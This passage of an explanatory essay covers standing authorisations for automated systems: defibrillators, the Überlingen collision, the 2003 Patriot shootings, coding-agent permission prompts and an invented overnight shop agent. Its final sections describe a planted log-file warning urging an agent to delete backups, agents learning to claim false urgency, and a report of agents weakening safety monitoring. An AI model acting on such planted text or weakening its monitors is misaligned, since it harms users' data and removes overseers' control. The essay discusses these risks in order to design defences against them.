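Both new settings greatly reduced inappropriate therapy. The risk of death was 55 per cent lower with the high-rate setting and 44 per cent lower with the delayed setting, though the second difference was not quite statistically significant. Patients with the new settings did not faint significantly more often.

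It is less clear why fewer of them died. Shocks can weaken the heart muscle and trigger new rhythm problems, but most of the inappropriate therapy in the trial was pacing. Observational studies don't answer the question, because patients who need therapy tend to be more seriously ill. *Predictors and Prognostic Significance of Appropriate Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Therapy* cites trials in which even patients who received appropriate therapy were more than three or five times as likely to die as those who received none, depending on the trial. Random assignment makes MADIT-RIT much stronger evidence than these comparisons, though it recorded only 71 deaths.

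Later evidence on shock rates is encouraging. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* gives a rate of 7 per cent over four years with modern settings, or a little under 2 per cent a year. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices acted only above 220 beats a minute. The rate of inappropriate therapy was 2 per cent a year, and researchers attributed no deaths to the settings.

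### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects other aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend, but the pilots had to fly the manoeuvres themselves.

About 43 seconds before the collision, an air traffic controller noticed the danger and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who soon repeated the instruction, so both aircraft descended and collided.

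Either instruction could have separated the aircraft if both crews had acted on the same plan. The two TCAS units had coordinated by radio which aircraft would climb. The controller could not see their advice and had spoken only to the Tupolev. In such a conflict, crews have better reason to follow TCAS than the controller, even if the controller is generally more capable, because TCAS coordinates both aircraft.

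The guidance for pilots had been unclear and partly contradictory. In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its procedures so that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path until the conflict is over.

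### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) draws on his more than 35 years of work with Patriot as an Army psychologist.

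During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The official review by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the units operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the units engaged enemy missiles nine times, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights.

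On 22 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery mistook it for a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The Tornado's identification transponder had probably lost power without the aircrew knowing. The battery had not loaded one set of identification codes, and its main communications equipment was still on the way from the US, so the Patriot crew couldn't see the wider airspace picture.

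The Ministry of Defence says the crew launched the missile, but Hawley attributes the 2003 shootings to the automatic mode. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had followed the rules and found no negligence.

Commanders then added a human step by putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready, but they left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, the system falsely detected another missile. The officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare to fire. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired, and its missile hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18.

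An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thinks the board's criticism relied on hindsight. The Air Force responded by requiring its specific approval for every Patriot shot. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get approval, so the change in effect removed Patriot from combat. No more missiles came, which Hawley calls lucky.

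### A narrow action and a trigger that fits the place

These cases suggest seven conditions for a standing authorisation, although none of them holds without qualification.

The designer should limit both the actions a machine may take without asking and the harm that a mistaken activation can do. Auto GCAS can only pull the aircraft up and return control to the pilot. Firing one missile at one target is just as narrow an action, but it killed three people in 2003.

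It should also be possible to test the trigger thoroughly before anyone relies on it. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* reports that a civilian version prevented 98.5 per cent of collisions across more than 60,000 simulated conditions.

Patriot's trigger could also be tested, and in the Tornado's case it worked as programmed. But its criteria covered radar-seeking missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it started its descent. The British investigators thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. A test shows little unless it uses the traffic and threats of the place where the machine will operate.

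### How often it is wrong, and how late it should act

Whoever gives the permission needs to know the false-alarm rate. A doctor can tell a patient that a modern defibrillator has roughly a 2 per cent chance per year of treating them by mistake, and the patient can weigh that against the risk of sudden death.

For Patriot, a rate that sounds excellent would have been misleading. Two mistaken shootings in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, but they made up two of only 11 engagements, or 18 per cent. If *N* is the number of harmless cases, *f* the chance of a false alarm in each and *M* the number of real threats that trigger the system, the share of activations that are wrong is

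N × f / (N × f + M)

Bringing that share down to 1 per cent with nine real threats would have required Patriot to make no more than about one mistake per 450,000 flights. A designer should therefore ask what share of activations would be wrong when real threats are as rare as they will be in use.

Small trials can miss needless interventions. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, report few nuisance activations for a civilian system in 53 test flights. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* checked a version of the same NASA software against records of more than 8,000 ordinary flights and found that it would have intervened needlessly on over 30 per cent of them, especially near airports. The set-ups differed, so both results may be right, but the larger sample of ordinary flights is better evidence about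 everyday use. LeClair and colleagues note that pilots often ignore or disable systems that give repeated false alarms.

Acting as late as is safe reduces false alarms, because some apparent emergencies resolve themselves. MADIT-RIT is the best evidence for this. The system would also probably have reclassified the Tornado if the missile crew had held fire while the aircraft's flight path changed. But a defibrillator that waits too long may let the patient faint and fall.

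The nuclear rule also limits this condition, because it requires automatic systems to respond promptly. Waiting is useful only when a needless activation does real harm and the delay is likely to reveal the mistake. If starting an emergency cooling pump by mistake does little harm, there is no reason to wait for the last safe moment.

### Who prevails, who can stop it and who checks

Überlingen is the clearest example of why people should decide in advance whose instruction prevails. The second Patriot shooting shows that such a rule must also be unmistakable when people apply it. A person had the final say over whether the launchers could fire, but the officer who gave the order to prepare them did not realise that it was also the order to fire.

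People usually want a way to override the machine, with good reason. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) counts letting the pilot intervene as part of doing no harm. LeClair and colleagues require a manual disconnect in civilian aircraft.

An override can also defeat the protection, because a disoriented pilot may fight the manoeuvre that would save the aircraft. According to the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, an early Auto GCAS test team let pilots override the system at any time, but changed its mind after extensive testing and talks with other test pilots. Nuclear plants use a sensible compromise, in which operators can add protection but can't remove it while the danger signal persists. This works only if more protection is always safer, which is not true of a missile battery.

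Somebody should review every activation, as doctors can with defibrillators. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* recommends remote monitoring whenever feasible. A review also has to lead to changes in permissions already in force. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* notes that far more patients have older devices with their original settings than receive a new one each year.

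A hasty response to a review can do further harm, as the two Patriot shootings show. They were 11 days apart, and the safeguard commanders added after the first helped to cause the second. When an activation has killed someone, it is safer to suspend the permission until somebody has tested the remedy, if people can manage without the machine in the meantime.

The driverless taxi in the opening example was allowed to steer around any unidentified object if the next lane was clear. That wording meets almost none of the seven conditions. A better version, with invented figures, might read as follows.

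| Condition | Wording for the taxi |
|---|---|
| Action | Move one lane over and return, at no more than 50 km/h, and never into oncoming traffic |
| Trigger | Two kinds of sensor detect the object, and both confirm that the next lane is empty |
| False alarms | No more than one needless swerve in 50, measured on this city's streets |
| Timing | Ask at once, and swerve only when waiting any longer would make it unsafe |
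| Precedence | An answer counts if it arrives before the swerve begins; after that, the taxi completes the manoeuvre |
| Override | Remote staff can withdraw the permission for one street or the whole fleet |
| Review | A person checks the recording of every swerve within a day |

If changing lanes takes two seconds, a taxi travelling at 50 km/h that detects the object 60 metres ahead can wait about 2.3 seconds for an answer. Very few people will reply in that time, so the taxi's safety depends almost entirely on the other terms.

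### Is a veto with seconds to use it real oversight?

Some critics hold that a person with seconds to stop a machine oversees it in name only. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, takes this view and examines the Patriot shootings alongside three cases in which air defences shot down airliners. Hawley reaches a similar view from inside the Army. US policy requires "positive human control" of such weapons, but in his experience people consider the requirement met if there is a "warm body" at the controls.

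The argument rests on the limits of a human veto as well as the shortage of time. A veto is useful if the person notices the problem, knows something the machine doesn't and is willing to contradict it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, which was enough time to press a button. But they lacked independent information and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Hawley adds that people are very poor at watching a machine for hours and then intervening well. A nominal veto can also leave the operator with the blame, as the recommended reprimand shows.

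Others argue that advance approval and later review are real oversight, and often better than a decision made on the spot. People still use their judgement, but they judge the rule instead of each case, and they can take months to do it. Nuclear inspectors examine a plant's safety analysis before a fault occurs, and test pilots helped to decide when Auto GCAS should act. A trial with 1,500 patients showed that defibrillators should wait longer, which nobody could have learned by watching one patient's heart and approving each shock.

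The critics' best reply is that a rule can stay in force after the circumstances it was made for have changed. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Hawley thinks a high level of automation was right for Safeguard. The Army then used the same logic in crowded airspace without thinking hard enough about the difference. Later review can correct such a mistake but can't undo the deaths it caused.

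Much of the disagreement is therefore about how closely future cases will resemble the ones people considered when they gave permission, and how bad the first few mistakes could be. Auto GCAS does well on both counts because terrain rarely changes and a needless pull-up is normally harmless. Patriot did badly on both, but Hawley accepts that people can't approve each shot in time if dozens of missiles arrive at once, so requiring approval would not have fully solved the problem.

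The nuclear rule suggests that the operator can have a last-second veto, but that the designer should give it no credit in the safety analysis until tests show that people use it well. An army could test this by adding false tracks to its exercises and counting how often crews veto attacks on them in time, and how often they mistakenly veto attacks on real threats.

If crews stopped 30 per cent of false alarms and 5 per cent of justified shots, their veto would prevent on average 0.6 mistaken shots and 0.45 justified ones across Patriot's two false alarms and nine real missiles. Whether that is an improvement depends on what each missile would have hit, and the people who write the authorisation have far more time to consider that than the crew does.

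## Applying the choices to AI agents

The Patriot crew had about a minute to judge one shot, whereas a developer working with an AI coding agent may get a hundred approval requests in a day, most of them trivial, and can usually take as long as they like to answer. A *coding agent* is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands on a computer. It can send the user a *permission prompt* to get approval for a single action, or a question during the task when it needs a decision or a missing fact.

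### How agents ask people at the end of 2026

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, typically works for about 45 seconds after a user's message before it stops. New users interrupt it in 5 per cent of these turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent. Experienced users also let it run without approving anything in over 40 per cent of sessions, compared with roughly 20 per cent for new users.

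Anthropic thinks that as people gain experience, they move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, although people who stayed for 750 sessions probably differed from other users at the start.

On the hardest tasks, Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often as on the easiest, and more often than people interrupt it. When it stops by itself, it most often does so to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops). Only 11 per cent of stops are to get approval for an action. Anthropic warns that the agent may still ask at the wrong moments. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that it asked for clarification in only about 3 per cent of turns. The two studies cover different users and may define a question differently, so a designer shouldn't treat either rate as typical.

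Permission prompts are much more common. Users approve 97 per cent of them but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that users are careless, since most commands are probably safe.

In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the software replaced one prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it, with a rate of about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

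The testers had no code of their own at risk, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product, so the gap may be smaller in real work. Still, a person who approves a long series of prompts seems to add very little protection.

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used the automated check by default. If the check blocks an action, the agent tries another approach, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session it asks the user. If no user is available, as in a scheduled job, the process ends, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Stopping prevents the dangerous action but could leave the job half done. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

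In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) released logs that show how long coding agents wait for their users. The logs come from 43 developers who use Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The median wait for the user's next message is about 86 seconds, according to the project's website, SyFI's *TraceLab*. One wait in ten lasts longer than about 15 minutes, and one in a hundred longer than 11 hours. Many of these waits follow finished work rather than a question, and the figures leave out sessions to which nobody returned.

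Approvals account for little of the waiting time. SyFI reports that for nine in ten of Codex's actions, the delay that could include an approval was 0.31 seconds or less, which is too short for anyone to have read a prompt.

Figures like these probably describe mostly daytime work. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.5 million US GitHub Copilot sessions from one week in June 2026 and found that activity fell substantially overnight.

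Slow answers often do no harm. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) describes 20 working agents in detail, only five of which need to respond in real time. Seven others have human reviewers who work on a relaxed schedule.

But people can easily miss the moment when an agent needs them. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who use agents daily, and 11 of them switched to other work while they waited. One participant often missed the end of a run even when watching for it. The researchers then built a side chat that points out decisions the agent has made without asking. In a test with 16 people, it helped participants stay on task and notice gaps in their instructions, but it also increased their mental workload.

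### What developers tell models about timing

Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes how the company wants its model to behave. The version published in January 2026 advises Claude to raise concerns before starting a task rather than abandon it midway, because half-finished work can do more harm than either finishing or never starting. Waiting for a person can delay a long task, so Claude should look for ways to avoid the delay, such as asking a question and continuing with other work, or making choices that are easy to reverse. A pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

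OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) relies more on limits set in advance. The user and the agent agree on a *scope of autonomy*, which covers the goals the agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must pause. Every scope needs a shutdown timer. When it runs out, the agent stops until somebody confirms a new scope. The agent may not go beyond its scope even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest. Within the scope, it should prefer reversible steps and back up data before irreversible ones. OpenAI also warns against very narrow scopes, because people who have to confirm trivial actions get used to confirming everything.

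This wording dates from 27 October 2025. OpenAI updated the document in December 2025 and August 2026, but its *Model Release Notes* list no changes to the rules on autonomy. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, still describes agents as filling in missing details themselves while controlling side effects.

The difference matters most when a user stops replying. Anthropic leaves the model to judge what it can safely continue. OpenAI lets it continue only with what the scope already allows, until the timer stops it. OpenAI's approach is more predictable, but a timer is safe only if the agent can stop safely when it runs out. Stopping halfway through a database move like the one described earlier could itself cause damage. OpenAI reduces this risk by asking models to prepare for an abrupt shutdown before irreversible steps. Both companies leave the number of minutes to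 whoever deploys the agent.

### When a chatbot detects a possible suicide crisis

A delay of minutes can be fatal when a chatbot's user is thinking of suicide. In May 2026, OpenAI began letting adult ChatGPT users name a friend, relative or carer whom it may alert in such a case. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the steps.

1. An automated monitor detects a serious concern about self-harm.
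2. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and encourages the user to get in touch with them first, with suggestions for how to begin.
3. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the situation.
4. If they share the concern, ChatGPT sends the contact a short message that gives the general reason but no details of the chat.

OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour. Its announcement contains no figures on how often reviewers meet this target and no rule for what happens if they miss it. The target covers only the review. Afterward, the contact still has to see the message, which may arrive while they are asleep, and then reach the user.

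The scheme's best feature is that users can get support without waiting for the reviewers. ChatGPT still encourages them to call crisis lines or emergency services when appropriate, and before any review it suggests that they reach out to their chosen contact. The review helps prevent false alarms, which could frighten a relative or discourage the user from talking about their feelings again. But no message goes out without a review, so if many alerts arrive at once, the contact may hear nothing for hours.

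OpenAI could let users choose in advance whether ChatGPT should notify the contact anyway if no reviewer has looked at the alert within the hour. Some users would put privacy first, and others speed. To judge the scheme, outsiders would need to know what share of alerts are reviewed on time, with nights shown separately, and how long contacts take to open the message. They would also need to compare outcomes to find out whether the alerts prevent deaths, because even excellent times wouldn't show that.

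### Corrupted data at 3 a.m.

In this invented case, an AI agent runs an online shop overnight. At 3 a.m. it sees signs that a fault is overwriting customers' delivery addresses. The engineer on call usually replies in ten minutes.

At 3:30 the shop sends the night's orders to its courier, and after that parcels will go to the wrong addresses. The engineer needs five minutes to act, so an answer is useful until 3:25, which gives a time budget of 25 minutes. In the meantime, the fault damages 40 records a minute. Each costs 3 euros to repair, for a total of 120 euros a minute.

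Suppose the engineer has answered half of past night calls within 10 minutes, 68 per cent within 15 and 83 per cent within 25. If the agent relied on this engineer alone, it would miss the deadline about one time in six.

The first holding action is to save a *snapshot*, a copy of the current database, without replacing any older copy made before the fault began. The second is to switch the shop to read-only mode, so that customers can look at products but not order anything or change their details. If this stops the fault from spreading, the shop loses only about 20 euros a minute in sales. Read-only mode is worthwhile if the chance that the corruption is real exceeds 20/120, or one in six. At midday, when read-only mode might lose the shop 400 euros a minute, it would do more harm than the fault.

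Nobody should have to work this out at 3 a.m., so the shop's managers settle it months earlier in a standing authorisation.

| Time | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 3:00 | Two separate checks find corrupted data | Message the engineer on call and save a snapshot |
| 3:02 | Both checks still find it | Switch to read-only mode |
| 3:10 | No reply | Telephone a second engineer |
| 3:25 | No reply from either | Hold the courier's list until a person releases it |
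| 3:40 | Still no reply | Telephone the duty manager, and repeat until somebody answers |
| 10:00 | In every case | Someone who was not on call reviews the night |

If the second engineer answers as quickly as the first, the chance that neither has replied by 3:25 is 0.17 × 0.32, or about 5 per cent. Calling both at 3:00 would reduce it to 3 per cent but wake the second engineer every time instead of half the time. Both percentages assume that the two engineers miss calls for unrelated reasons, so the second call shouldn't depend on the same app as the first.

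The time-out for the courier's list is set as late as possible, in line with the stopping rule. The agent is never authorised to repair the records itself, however long it waits for a reply, because a bad repair could overwrite correct addresses. It can compare the snapshot with the last clean copy and draft a repair for the engineer to check.

Four hours in read-only mode would cost the shop about 4,800 euros, compared with 28,800 euros of repairs if the fault ran unchecked. But read-only mode becomes expensive when customers return at about 7 a.m., so the authorisation expires at 7, and the shop must make sure it can reach a manager before then.

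The managers also have to limit false alarms. If real corruption occurs twice a year, read-only mode is worthwhile only with fewer than ten false alarms a year, because at ten, only one alarm in six would be real.

When the engineer wakes, the message should begin with the state of the shop, such as "No new damage since 3:02. You have time to look." If the engineer replies "return to normal" while both checks still find corruption, the shop stays in read-only mode until the second engineer confirms, because a person who has just woken up can easily press the wrong button.

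### What to log, and how to run a drill

The reviewer needs a record that the agent can't edit. It should contain:

- the raw readings from both checks, with times
- when each message went out, arrived, was opened and received an answer, including those that nobody answered
- exactly what the engineer saw and replied
- each action, the clause of the authorisation that allowed it, and how to undo it
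- when each holding action began and ended
- the agent's own explanation, kept apart from the readings
- whether the corruption turned out to be real, and what the night cost

Most of the arrangements in the table will go unused for months, so any faults can go unnoticed. A drill on a copy of the shop can expose them.

| Possible failure | Drill | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer doesn't wake | Send an unannounced test message at 3 a.m. | No usable answer by 3:25 |
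| Nobody answers | Ask both engineers to ignore the calls | The courier's list goes out anyway |
| The checks miss corruption | Damage some addresses in the copy | No alarm within two minutes |
| The checks raise false alarms | Replay a busy night and a large, legitimate import | Read-only mode starts |
| Read-only mode leaks | Try to change data through every route, including scheduled jobs | Any change succeeds |
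| The snapshot is useless | Restore it on a spare machine | Missing or unreadable records |
| The engineer approves without reading | Include a harmful repair in the draft | The engineer accepts it |
| The agent exceeds its permission | Plant a false emergency in a log file | The agent tries anything not on the list |

A few drills can reveal a broken step, but they are too few to show that a rare failure is rare.

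### False claims of urgency

Critics point out that such exemptions reward a system for claiming urgency. An agent trained with rewards for finishing tasks could learn that warning of disaster gets it past a restriction. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by planting a warning in a log file that every customer's data will be lost unless the agent deletes the backups at once.

OpenAI's Model Spec addresses part of this. It states that a message claiming thousands will die unless the model acts should not change how the model applies higher-level rules. This works only if the model resists persuasive arguments every time. It is safer to design the exemption so that such arguments have no effect.

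In the shop, the two checks run in separate software, and the agent's assessment is not part of the trigger. The agent can message an engineer at any time, so claiming urgency can get a person's attention sooner but gives the agent no extra powers. Everything on the list is reversible, and somebody reviews every use.

Anthropic's automated check already works partly this way. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. Anthropic reports that in an early test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, the check missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses the company examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

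The agent also must not be able to change the checks. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

These defences have limits. An attacker who can corrupt a few addresses can trigger a real alarm and close the shop every night. The four-hour limit caps the loss at about 4,800 euros a night, and after a second alarm in a week the managers should suspend the authorisation or change the trigger. Actions described as reversible can also have lasting effects. Customers who couldn't order at 4 a.m. may have bought elsewhere, and a snapshot creates a second copy of everyone's address that a thief might find. A review comes after the harm, and a reviewer who sees fifty harmless uses may start approving them as automatically as users approve prompts.

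The most serious drawback is that the agent may be unable to stop a real emergency that isn't on the list. If the fault were deleting photographs instead of changing addresses, neither check would detect it, and the agent could only keep calling people. For a shop, this is probably acceptable, because nobody has tested the agent's judgement in an unforeseen emergency. The managers can add the case to the list the next morning. Where an unlisted emergency could kill someone before anyone replies, managers should have someone awake and on duty.
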